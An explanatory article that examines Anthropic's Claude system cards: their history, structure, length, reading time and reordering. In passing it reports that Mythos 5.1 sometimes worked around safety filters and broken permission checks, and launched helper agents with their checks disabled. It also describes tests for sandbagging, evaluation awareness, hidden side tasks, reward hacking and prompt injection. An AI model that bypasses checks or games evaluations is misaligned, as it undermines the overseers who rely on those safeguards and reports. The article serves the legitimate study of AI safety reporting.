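# How long, how organised and how readable are Anthropic's Claude system cards?

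## What is a Claude system card, and what is it for?

A Claude system card is a document that Anthropic publishes when it releases a new Claude language model. In it, the company reports what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and what protections were put in place before release. Anthropic runs most of these tests itself, so the card is outsiders' main source of information about the results. The first card was about forty pages long, and recent ones for the strongest models are more than two hundred.

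### Model cards and system cards

The system card descends from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should attach a one- to two-page record of how well it works, and for whom. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, were worried about a series of commercial systems, including face detectors, whose errors came to light only after companies had put them to use and fell hardest on groups such as darker-skinned women. Electronic components come with datasheets that give their performance under stated conditions, but the researchers saw nothing comparable for machine learning.

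Their template has nine headings, running from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. Its main requirement is that developers report results by group, and by combinations of groups, instead of giving a single accuracy figure. The paper includes a completed one-page card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Error rates split by age and sex show, for instance, that the program was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other people as smiling. A line under intended use warns against using the program to judge emotion. Someone building a photo app could read the card in a few minutes and find a reason to use the program or avoid it.

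Mitchell and colleagues intended a model card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks, so the debate over whether to release the model would already have taken place elsewhere. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on "the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. They listed third-party auditing among the tools that should be used alongside cards.

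The term "system card" is newer than "model card", and its origin is less clear. Promptfoo's *System cards go hard*, a blog post from a company that sells AI testing tools, gives the usual distinction that a model card describes the model itself, while a system card describes the model as deployed. The post names the card for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, from 2022, as possibly the first, though researchers at Meta had used the term earlier. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed. Researchers have also made more formal proposals. The essay *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* mentions one built around an accountability benchmark and a later one, "Hazard-Aware System Cards", that would connect each hazard to the controls against it.

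Anthropic's own products illustrate the difference between a model card and a system card. *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, states that the two share identical weights, the numbers set by training. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for customers it has vetted. A model card in the strict sense could not distinguish the two, but in the system card Anthropic notes which of them it tested.

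Anthropic switched from "model card" to "system card" between Claude 3 and Claude 3.7. Its developer documentation lists a "Claude 3 Model Card" for the models from March 2024, and a "System Card" for each release from Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) onward. Claude 3.5, in between, got only an addendum, a short supplement to an existing card. An older copy of the documentation lists the *Claude 3 model card*, "with an addendum for 3.5", next to the Claude 3.7 system card. Anthropic doesn't explain the change in either version.

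The older term "model card" is still in use, and for recent Claude models it means the same document as "system card". The documentation still groups the series under the heading "Model cards". In the list of corrections to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one entry replaces "model card" with "system card" on page 13, and another, four days later, refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". Outside writers also mix the terms. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, uses both within a few sentences.

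### A PDF that changes after publication

A system card is a PDF that Anthropic publishes online alongside a model. The one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 opens with a dated title page, a four-page summary and a five-page table of contents, followed by numbered sections on the different areas of testing.

Anthropic may revise a system card after publication, and a revised card has a changelog at the front that lists the corrections by date. Many of these are minor. The December 5 entry in the Claude Opus 4.5 card (Anthropic, 2025) lists a doubled "of" and a wrong figure number. But it also lists a new paragraph clarifying that Anthropic had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Training on that reasoning could teach a model to write what its trainers want to see, making bad behaviour harder to catch by reading it.

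The Opus 4.6 changelog also includes both minor and substantive changes. Anthropic changed one benchmark score by a tenth of a point. It also narrowed its description of a commitment from "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models" that exceed them, explaining that this was the wording of the original promise. Anthropic rewrote passages of the Claude Fable 5 card after launch because it had changed one of the safeguards they described. Anyone quoting a card should check which revision they have.

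### The policy behind the tests

Much of a card's vocabulary comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's framework for the catastrophic risks its models might pose. In the policy, Anthropic commits to testing its models regularly against set thresholds and publishing the results, which appear in the card's "RSP evaluations" section.

Two of the thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic defines a model as having CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of these weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats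 Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it falls short of CB-2.

The same section covers two "autonomy threat models". The first is the danger that an AI system with wide access to sensitive assets, and some ability to hide what it does, takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. The second is the danger from AI that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, including in AI research.

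These thresholds describe what a model can do, while an AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a set of protections, with higher numbers for stricter ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse* describes two parts of ASL-3. One prevents misuse, mainly with automated filters that monitor the model's inputs and outputs. The other protects the model's weights from theft, with more than 100 security controls such as requiring two people to authorise an action. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, and released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2. Anthropic now uses thresholds and ASLs together. For Claude Opus 5.5, of September 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports that it deployed the model "with ASL-3 protections, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

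### Alignment and welfare

The alignment assessment, which is separate from the RSP section, tests whether the model acts as its developer and users intend. In its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic counts both deception and cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour. For Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour, monitored its use inside the company and tested whether it could carry out a secret side task without detection. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

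In the model welfare assessment, Anthropic considers whether people should be concerned about "the potential consciousness and experiences of the models themselves", a question quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025). Anthropic interviews the model about its circumstances, offers it choices between tasks, and looks for expressions of distress during training and use. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 has a mildly positive view of its situation. It is unclear how much weight this finding deserves, and the model's own most frequent concern was that it might be answering positively only because Anthropic had trained it to.

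### Whom Anthropic writes the cards for

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of intended reader, including AI practitioners, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by a model's decisions who might use the card to seek a remedy.

Anthropic gives no such list in the summary or introduction of the Mythos 5.1 card, where it defines the document by its contents, as "a set of pre-deployment evaluations". The same phrase appears near the start of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic comes closest to stating a purpose in the RSP section of the Mythos 5.1 card. It writes there that system cards and Risk Reports, the periodic reports that assess risk across all of its models, exist "to communicate our risk assessments", and that a system card "discusses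 the new model's capabilities, safeguards, and deployment decisions". It does not name an audience in that passage.

Anthropic's other pages give mixed hints about who the cards are for. In the developer documentation, the cards are listed near code samples and a glossary, where a programmer would look. The launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refers anyone reading about the new product to the card for the alignment assessment "in full". On the Transparency Hub, a web page of short summaries, Anthropic says it has "distilled comprehensive technical assessments into accessible highlights", which suggests it regards the full card as specialist reading.

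### Three jobs for one document

Claude system cards have no stated audience, so their purpose has to be inferred from what Anthropic puts in them and how people use them. Judging by these, a card has at least three purposes: to inform users, to justify a release and to give researchers evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to inform users, and Anthropic's cards still do some of this. A business choosing a model can learn from Anthropic's September 2026 card that Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless requests, or that the model matches Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. The original template also put a plain account of what the model should not be used for near the start. In Anthropic's card, that information is mostly elsewhere, and the introduction briefly refers readers to the company's separate Usage Policy.

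Justifying a release is more demanding, and Mitchell and colleagues had assigned that job to a review before the card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on the documents of several AI companies, proposes judging a justification by whether an outside reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the protections, then to the remaining risk. A reader can do this for CB-1 in the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic set 0.80 as a notable score on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, where human experts average 0.221. On a third test, which involved getting DNA orders past the screening that synthesis companies use, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold, acted as though it had, and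 judged the remaining risk low but not negligible. That decision makes sense even if the model's exact capability is unsettled, because the protections apply either way.

Anthropic relies more on judgement when it decides that a model has *not* crossed a threshold, and readers have disputed these decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the next pair of models, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the new model stays below CB-2 but complained that outsiders can't tell how much higher it would have had to score to be above it. He rejected the decision on automated research outright, citing an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had based the corresponding decision partly on not seeing a sustained doubling. METR's estimate is close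 enough to a doubling to make the decision open to real dispute, and outsiders can dispute it on these grounds only because Anthropic published its criterion.

Researchers also use the cards as evidence, sometimes about the company more than the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, and does not evaluate the models directly.

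Work of this sort depends on details that a customer would skip. In the Mythos 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic mentions that it updated the virology test with images. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not think the differences are meaningful, and it may well be right. But without that note, a researcher comparing scores across cards would see Opus 5 getting worse at virology when only the test had changed.

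## How long have the cards become?

Anthropic's system cards grew from 42 pages for Claude 3 in March 2024 to 317 pages for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The growth was uneven, and the card for the next pair of Fable and Mythos models was a third shorter. Page counts also overstate the growth in text, because the later cards have less text on each page.

### Page counts since Claude 3

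The table covers the cards for Opus, Mythos and Fable models, and for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, which were each the first model released under their version number. Claude 3 and Claude 4 each had one card for the whole family. An unmarked page count is the number printed on the last page of the PDF. An asterisk marks an unconfirmed figure or date, and a dash means there is no figure. The dates up to June 2026 follow systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, a reference list of Claude releases. That list also includes a 2023 model card for Claude 2, which predates the period covered here.

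| Card | Released | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 123 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 147* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 212* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 244* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 232* |
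| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 244* |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 317 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026* | – |

Two of the confirmed counts differ from figures published elsewhere. In a May 2025 blog post, *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, the programmer Simon Willison put the Claude 4 card at 120 pages, but he may have been rounding. For Fable 5, the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and Bike4Mind's software documentation page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* both give 319 pages, while the copy that Anthropic revised on 11 June ends at page 317. Anthropic rewrote several passages in that revision, so the original may have been slightly longer, but the changelog lists no change in length.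 The two-page gap is under one per cent and doesn't affect the trend.

The cards' length hardly changed in the first year. The card for the three Claude 3 models had 42 pages, and the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone had 43. The Claude 4 card, published three months later, was almost three times as long, partly because Anthropic had added separate assessments of alignment and model welfare. If the unconfirmed page counts are right, the length grew by fewer than thirty pages in total over the next two cards, then by about sixty with the Opus 4.6 card.

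Some of the longest cards came with more capable models, but a more capable model has not always had a longer card. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its most capable model to date, and its card was apparently longer than any before it. The card for Opus 4.7, nine days later, seems to have been twelve pages shorter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were more capable again, and their card was about 73 pages longer than the one for Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier. But the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has only 212 pages, although Anthropic called that model its most capable too.

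That is the only confirmed count after the June peak. About two-thirds of the reduction came from the alignment assessment, and the main sections stayed the same. No confirmed counts show whether the cards for Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are also shorter than the peak. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the reviewer treats a card of more than 200 pages as normal, which is weak evidence of the usual length. The cards may have settled at roughly their early 2026 length, but one confirmed count is too little to establish that.

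### Addenda and cards for smaller models

Anthropic has also published shorter supplements, and separate cards for cheaper models that accompany a stronger one.

| Document | Released | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 8 |
| Addendum for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 14 |
| Addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – |
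| Card for Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | – |
| Card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | – |
| Card for Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | – |
| Card for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | by 2 October 2026 | – |

The two addenda from 2024 are short, and some of their pages are only references or screenshots. References fill two of the eight pages in the first. The second has two pages of references and two of screenshots, which show the model entering data and searching the web.

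The Responsible Scaling Policy helps explain why Anthropic could be so brief. In the June 2024 addendum, Anthropic called Claude 3.5 Sonnet an evolution of the Claude 3 family. The policy required a full round of tests when a model reached four times the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last model tested, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached that threshold. Anthropic ran safety tests anyway but reported them in about a page.

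By the following year, the policy required new tests in two cases, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025): if a model was notably more capable than the last one, again defined as four times or more in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran only voluntary automated tests to track its progress.

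Opus 4.1 is the last model in the systems-analysis.ru list to be covered this way. Every release since then has had its own system card, including Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, whose version numbers suggest modest updates. This change affects the total volume as much as the growth of individual cards does. In 2024 Anthropic covered two rounds of updates in 22 pages. In spring 2026 it apparently used 232 pages for Opus 4.7 and 244 for Opus 4.8.

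### Why page counts mislead

A page in the Claude 3.7 card has about 50% more text than a page in the Fable 5 card. The next table gives the number of extractable characters in each PDF for the five cards where this figure is available.

| Card | Pages | Characters | Characters per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 42 | about 93,000 | 2,200 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 116,634 | 2,700 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 123 | 245,095 | 2,000 |
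| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 317 | 581,218 | 1,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 212 | 391,645 | 1,800 |

Between the Claude 3.7 and Fable 5 cards, the number of pages rose more than sevenfold but the amount of text only fivefold. Page counts can also understate growth. The Claude 3.7 card was only one page longer than the Claude 3 card but had about a quarter more text.

Layout accounts for some of the difference. The 3.7 card resembles an academic paper, with dense pages and a numbered bibliography. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic gave most of the dangerous-capability tests small headings, such as "Details", "Rationale" and "Threshold", followed by a separate heading for each model's score. These headings often have very little text under them. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, both models solved 22 of 39, and the card gives that result twice, under separate headings.

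The Fable 5 card has 22 pages outside its main text. The first eleven contain the title page, changelog, summary and contents list, which alone takes up seven pages. The last eleven are the appendix, which is mostly a table summarising the model's answers in welfare interviews and ends with a list of websites that Anthropic blocked during one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. That leaves 295 pages of numbered sections. The Fable 5.1 card has 195, so it is still about a third shorter when only these sections are counted.

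A changelog adds little text but can shift the page numbers. The Fable 5 card's changelog takes up page 2, so page references taken from a copy without it could be off by one. When Anthropic revised the Claude 4 card in September 2025, the extracted text grew by about 1,500 characters, or 0.6%.

Character counts also have faults. The total for Fable 5 includes web links. It also includes the PDF's navigation bookmarks, so most section headings are counted three times: in the contents list, above the section and in the bookmarks. The extracted text can also include chart labels, such as the row of axis percentages from each bar chart of human preferences in the 2024 addenda.

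A character count, however, ignores the pictures. According to Bike4Mind, the Fable 5 PDF is about 26 megabytes. Its text would take up less than one megabyte as a plain file, so most of the rest is probably charts and other images. A reader has to study many of those charts to follow the results, and neither measure includes the time this takes.

### How long a card takes to read

The Fable 5 card has about 580,000 characters. At six characters a word, counting spaces and punctuation, that is about 97,000 words, as long as many novels. An adult reading at 238 words a minute, a typical speed for non-fiction in English, would take roughly seven hours to read it.

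The same method gives reading times of just over an hour for Claude 3, about an hour and twenty minutes for Claude 3.7, nearly three hours for Claude 4 and a little over four and a half hours for Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 card would take most of a working day to read without breaks.

Both assumptions could easily be wrong. Technical writing uses longer words, and at seven characters a word the Fable 5 card would contain only about 83,000 words and take under six hours to read. But technical writing is also slower to read, and at six characters a word and 150 words a minute, the card would take almost eleven hours. The estimate also assumes that someone reads everything once, including the list of blocked websites, and spends no time studying charts, looking up earlier definitions or opening linked documents. Someone who skips the appendix and the benchmarks they don't care about would need much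 less time. The seven-hour estimate is therefore mainly useful for comparing one card with another.

### How often a new card appears

Anthropic published one card and two addenda in 2024, and five cards and one addendum in 2025. In 2026, it had published at least twelve cards by 9 November.

As far as can be estimated, Anthropic published the most pages in the nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June, when it released cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The four cards total 1,037 pages, using unconfirmed counts for the first three. Reading them all would take around 22 hours if those three have about as much text per page as the Fable 5 card. The first two, which total 476 pages, came out within ten days.

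At least seven cards appeared between 9 June and 9 November: those for Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, directs readers to the last of these for its test methods. The average gap between these cards was about three and a half weeks.

Only two of the seven cards, those for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, have a known length. Together they come to 529 pages, or a little over eleven hours of reading. If each of the other five takes as long as the Fable 5.1 card, all seven would take about 34 hours. If each takes half as long, the total is about 23. Over the five months, that is between an hour and an hour and a half a week, which is manageable for someone whose job is to follow AI companies but a lot for anyone reading in their spare time. The reading also comes in blocks of several hours, usually just when people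 want to know what a new model can do.

Regular readers can move faster than this estimate because much of the text carries over from one card to the next. For example, the paragraphs on crowd workers and on the web crawler that collects training data are nearly identical in the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cards. Reviewers who cover every release tend to concentrate on what is new. But a card's changelog lists only corrections to that card, so readers have to find most of the differences between two cards themselves, which slows them down.

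Revisions add to the reader's work. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card the day after publication to remove a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. It revised the Fable 5 card after two days. Early readers of either card had to check the changelog to see what had changed. The estimate also leaves out the Risk Reports.

The lengths of the current OpenAI and Google cards are unconfirmed, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic's are longer. Page counts alone also wouldn't show which company discloses more, because a company can put some of the information in companion documents, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports. A fair comparison would cover everything each company published about a model's safety at release, and would measure the amount of text as well as the number of pages.

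## What fills the pages, and how has the order changed?

The alignment assessment is the longest part of most of the recent Claude system cards. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it takes up 119 pages, slightly more than the sections on RSP evaluations, cyber, safeguards, agentic safety and model welfare combined. Capability benchmarks are the second longest part, although Anthropic gave them no section in two of its 2025 cards. Anthropic has also moved the RSP evaluations from last to first, and the benchmarks from the front to the back.

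### Pages in each section

The table gives the page count for each section of five cards, with the section's rounded share of the card in brackets. The counts come from the cards' tables of contents and cover each section from its first page to the page before the next section.

| Section | Claude 4 (May 2025) | Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Fable 5 (June 2026) | Fable 5.1 (Sept 2026) |
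|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP evaluations | 37 (30%) | 25 (17%) | 38 (18%) | 42 (13%) | 31 (15%) |
| Cyber | in RSP | 14 (10%) | in RSP | 12 (4%) | 14 (7%) |
| Safeguards | 8 (7%) | 9 (6%) | 27 (13%) | 18 (6%) | 18 (8%) |
| Agentic safety | 3 (2%) | 7 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 11 (3%) | 13 (6%) |
| Honesty and reward hacking | 13 (11%) | 9 (6%) | 7 (3%) | in alignment | in alignment |
| Alignment | 30 (24%) | 65 (44%) | 68 (32%) | 119 (38%) | 49 (23%) |
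| Model welfare | 22 (18%) | 9 (6%) | 8 (4%) | 34 (11%) | 27 (13%) |
| Capabilities | – | – | 30 (14%) | 56 (18%) | 40 (19%) |
| Introduction | 5 (4%) | 5 (3%) | 8 (4%) | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) |
| Front matter and appendix | 5 (4%) | 4 (3%) | 16 (8%) | 22 (7%) | 17 (8%) |
| Total | 123 | 147 | 212 | 317 | 212 |

In the safeguards section, Anthropic tests whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and how it handles subjects such as child safety, self-harm and political bias. Agentic safety covers whether a model acting on its own with tools will carry out harmful tasks, and whether attackers can steer it with instructions hidden in a web page or an email.

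Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) has no contents page, so it is not in the table. Its opening pages follow the template of Mitchell and colleagues much more closely than the opening pages of the later cards do. Page 2 covers intended, unintended and prohibited uses, with a warning that the models could support a lawyer or doctor but should not replace one. Short passages on training, security, labour and carbon offsets follow, and the benchmark results begin on page 4. By the Claude 4 card, Anthropic had cut the material on uses to two sentences that point to the Usage Policy and to test results. That card still has a paragraph on the company's carbon footprint, but the later ones have no heading for the topic.

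### Where the growth came from

The Fable 5 card is 170 pages longer than the Sonnet 4.5 card. The capabilities section accounts for 56 of those pages and the alignment section for 54, together about 65% of the growth. Model welfare added 25 pages and the RSP evaluations added 17.

The figure for alignment is a little too high. The Sonnet 4.5 card had nine pages in separate sections on honesty and on reward hacking, which means gaming a test or training task instead of doing it properly. Anthropic has since moved both subjects into the alignment section. If those nine pages count as alignment from the start, the section grew by 45 pages.

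Alignment's share of the pages fell from 65 of 147 (44%) in the Sonnet 4.5 card to 119 of 317 (about 37.5%) in the Fable 5 card because of the new benchmark pages. Without the capabilities section, alignment would make up 46% of the Fable 5 card, slightly more than in Sonnet 4.5's.

Sonnet 4.5 belonged to a cheaper line of models than Fable 5, which might distort the comparison. Opus 4.6 is a closer match, and the same sections differ most. Its card and the Fable 5 card differ by 105 pages, of which 51 are in alignment, 26 in capabilities and 26 in model welfare.

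The tests for catastrophic risks grew much less. Cyber tests have moved in and out of the RSP section, so the page counts here combine the two. They total 37 pages for Claude 4, 39 for Sonnet 4.5, 38 for Opus 4.6, 54 for Fable 5 and 45 for Fable 5.1. Between Claude 4 (mid-2025) and Opus 4.6 (early 2026), the card grew by 89 pages but these tests grew by only one, so their share of the card fell from 30% to 18%.

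The space given to model welfare has grown unevenly. It took up 22 pages in the Claude 4 card, fell to nine and then eight, and rose to 39 in the Mythos Preview card of April 2026. *Section 5*, a set of reader's notes on that card, places the welfare assessment on pages 144 to 182. According to the notes, Anthropic thought the model's large jump in capability made it a good subject for an in-depth assessment. The section has since run to 34 pages for Fable 5 and 27 for Fable 5.1.

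Anthropic added tests to the safeguards section because the old ones had become too easy. Sonnet 4.5 gave a harmless response to 99.29% of plainly harmful requests and refused only 0.02% of harmless ones. Anthropic wrote that these tests were "becoming saturated". When every model scores near 100%, a test can still reveal a sudden decline but can't separate good models from better ones. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced harder versions and reported them next to the originals. The section tripled to 27 pages, then shrank to 18 for Fable 5.

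### Inside the alignment section

The biggest change within the alignment section is how much space Anthropic gives to whether its own tests can be trusted. The Fable 5 card has a 36-page subsection called "Reliability of this assessment", which is longer than the entire 30-page alignment assessment in the Claude 4 card.

Fourteen of those 36 pages are about evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a model may behave better than it would in real use, so a good result would mean less. Another six pages cover sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Most of the rest is about whether the model could hide what it was doing, including how far people can rely on reading its written reasoning.

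Anthropic attributes some of this to Fable 5's underlying model, which often recognised tests or reasoned about how it would be graded, and did not always write this down. Anthropic therefore introduced more detailed measurements, some of which look at the model's internal activity instead of its words. This work, called interpretability, first appeared in the Sonnet 4.5 card, where it filled 26 of the 65 alignment pages.

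The rest of the Fable 5 section is closer to ordinary testing. The automated behavioural audit takes up 21 pages, compared with seven for Sonnet 4.5. In this audit, one AI model puts Claude through simulated situations and another scores the results. Another 29 pages cover targeted tests for problems such as reckless actions, false claims about finished work and overconfidence.

Much of this was gone three months later. Evaluation awareness and the analyses of the model's internals filled 34 pages of the Fable 5 card. The Fable 5.1 card has four pages of internal analyses and three on cases where the model wrote about being graded. Coverage of sandbagging shrank from six pages to less than one. A five-page test of how well the model follows its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of the values it should have, no longer has a heading in the alignment section, and neither does a four-page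 test of its decision theory. Anthropic may have reported some of these results under other tests, but readers comparing the cards have to search for them.

The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, already followed the same pattern, with 41 pages on alignment and 43 on capabilities. In it, Anthropic says it may skip some expensive tests when a model doesn't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. That reasoning applies to the RSP evaluations, which take up only 23 pages of the card. It can't explain the cuts in the Fable 5.1 card, because Anthropic described that model as its most capable.

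### RSP evaluations move to the front

The next table shows the section numbers for the parts that have moved most.

| Card | RSP evaluations | Cyber | Alignment | Model welfare | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 7 | in RSP | 4 | 5 | none |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | none |
| Opus 4.6 | 8 | in RSP | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The RSP evaluations seem to have moved to the front with the Mythos Preview card in April 2026, since that card's abstract lists them first. In a Chinese translation of the Opus 4.7 card, they come directly after the introduction. They also open the summary of the Sonnet 5 card, which covers a cheaper model that did not advance the frontier.

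The move was smaller than the section numbers suggest, because the older cards already gave their conclusions near the start. On page 9 of the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic announced that the model was well below the thresholds for the next safety level, ASL-4, and that it would release the model under ASL-3. But the main tests behind that decision did not start until page 123. In the Fable 5 card, the conclusions on chemical and biological weapons start on page 17 and the tests on page 19, so readers can compare them without going through a hundred pages of unrelated results.

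For alignment, the new order has the opposite effect. On pages 52 to 56, in the RSP section, Anthropic judges how likely Fable 5 is to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Most of the behavioural evidence comes after page 97. The Opus 4.6 card gave its overall assessment of sabotage risk on page 93, inside the alignment section and just before the evidence.

The scope of the RSP section has also changed. The Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards all have a short entry on radiological and nuclear risks, while the Fable 5 card covers only chemical and biological weapons under that part of the policy. Page counts for "RSP evaluations" therefore cover different subjects from card to card, even leaving aside the cyber tests.

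Anthropic has said little about why the order changed. In the introduction to the Fable 5.1 card, it lists the seven areas in section order without giving a reason. The most likely reason is that the card's purpose changed, though this is an inference from the timing. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026, the same month as the last two cards in the old order. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes a system card as covering, in particular, how the new model changes the most recent Risk Report. If a card is partly an update to that report, it makes sense for the update to come first.

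### Capability benchmarks leave and return

Benchmark results came early in the Claude 3 card. They had no section in the Claude 4 card, which Anthropic said "mainly focuses on safety-related testing", and Sonnet 4.5's card followed the same plan. Benchmarks had returned by November 2025, when Anthropic's description of the Opus 4.5 card began with "a detailed assessment of the model's capabilities". They were section 2 in both 4.6 cards. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic refers readers to section 8 for the capabilities of Opus 4.7, and in October 2026 it gave the same section number for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

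Anyone tracing a benchmark from one Claude model to the next will therefore find a gap in 2025, although some scores appear in unexpected places. The Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 cards have results on a harder subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in the RSP section, because Anthropic used coding ability as a sign of whether a model could automate AI research. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports the full benchmark in section 2 and the hard subset in section 8, so two different scores have nearly the same name.

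Section numbers below the top level often change between cards, so searching a PDF for a test's name works better than looking up its old section number. BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, is section 2.21.1 in the Opus 4.6 card and 2.20.1 in the Sonnet 4.6 card, published twelve days later. It is 8.14.2 for Fable 5 and 8.10.2 for Opus 5, and the Fable 5.1 card has no heading for it. MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it believes are false when someone pressures it, is 6.3.3.3 for Fable 5, 6.5.2 for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and 6.3.2.2 for Sonnet 5.5.

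A test may change but keep its name, as the virology test with images did. Anthropic used version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench for Opus 4.6, version 2.1 for Fable 5 and version 4.0 for Fable 5.1. OSWorld, GDPval-AA and FrontierSWE also changed versions between the June and September cards.

The capabilities section nearly doubled between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, from 30 pages to 56, partly because it covers a wider range of tests. The part on visual material grew from three benchmarks to nine, though one of these, the computer-use test OSWorld, previously had its own heading elsewhere. Fable 5's card also has eight pages on teams of AI agents working together. The capability results may be the most useful part of the card for a customer choosing a model, and they now start on page 251.

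### New kinds of material

Results from outside testers have become more common but still fill only a small part of a card. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic devoted about three pages of the alignment section to work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The Opus 4.6 card added the company Andon Labs and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

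By the Fable 5 card, outside testing had headings in the RSP, cyber and alignment sections. The UK institute appears under four of them, on cyber capabilities, the strength of the cyber safeguards, alignment, and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The outside-testing headings cover roughly a dozen of the card's 317 pages. No heading in the Fable 5.1 card names the institute.

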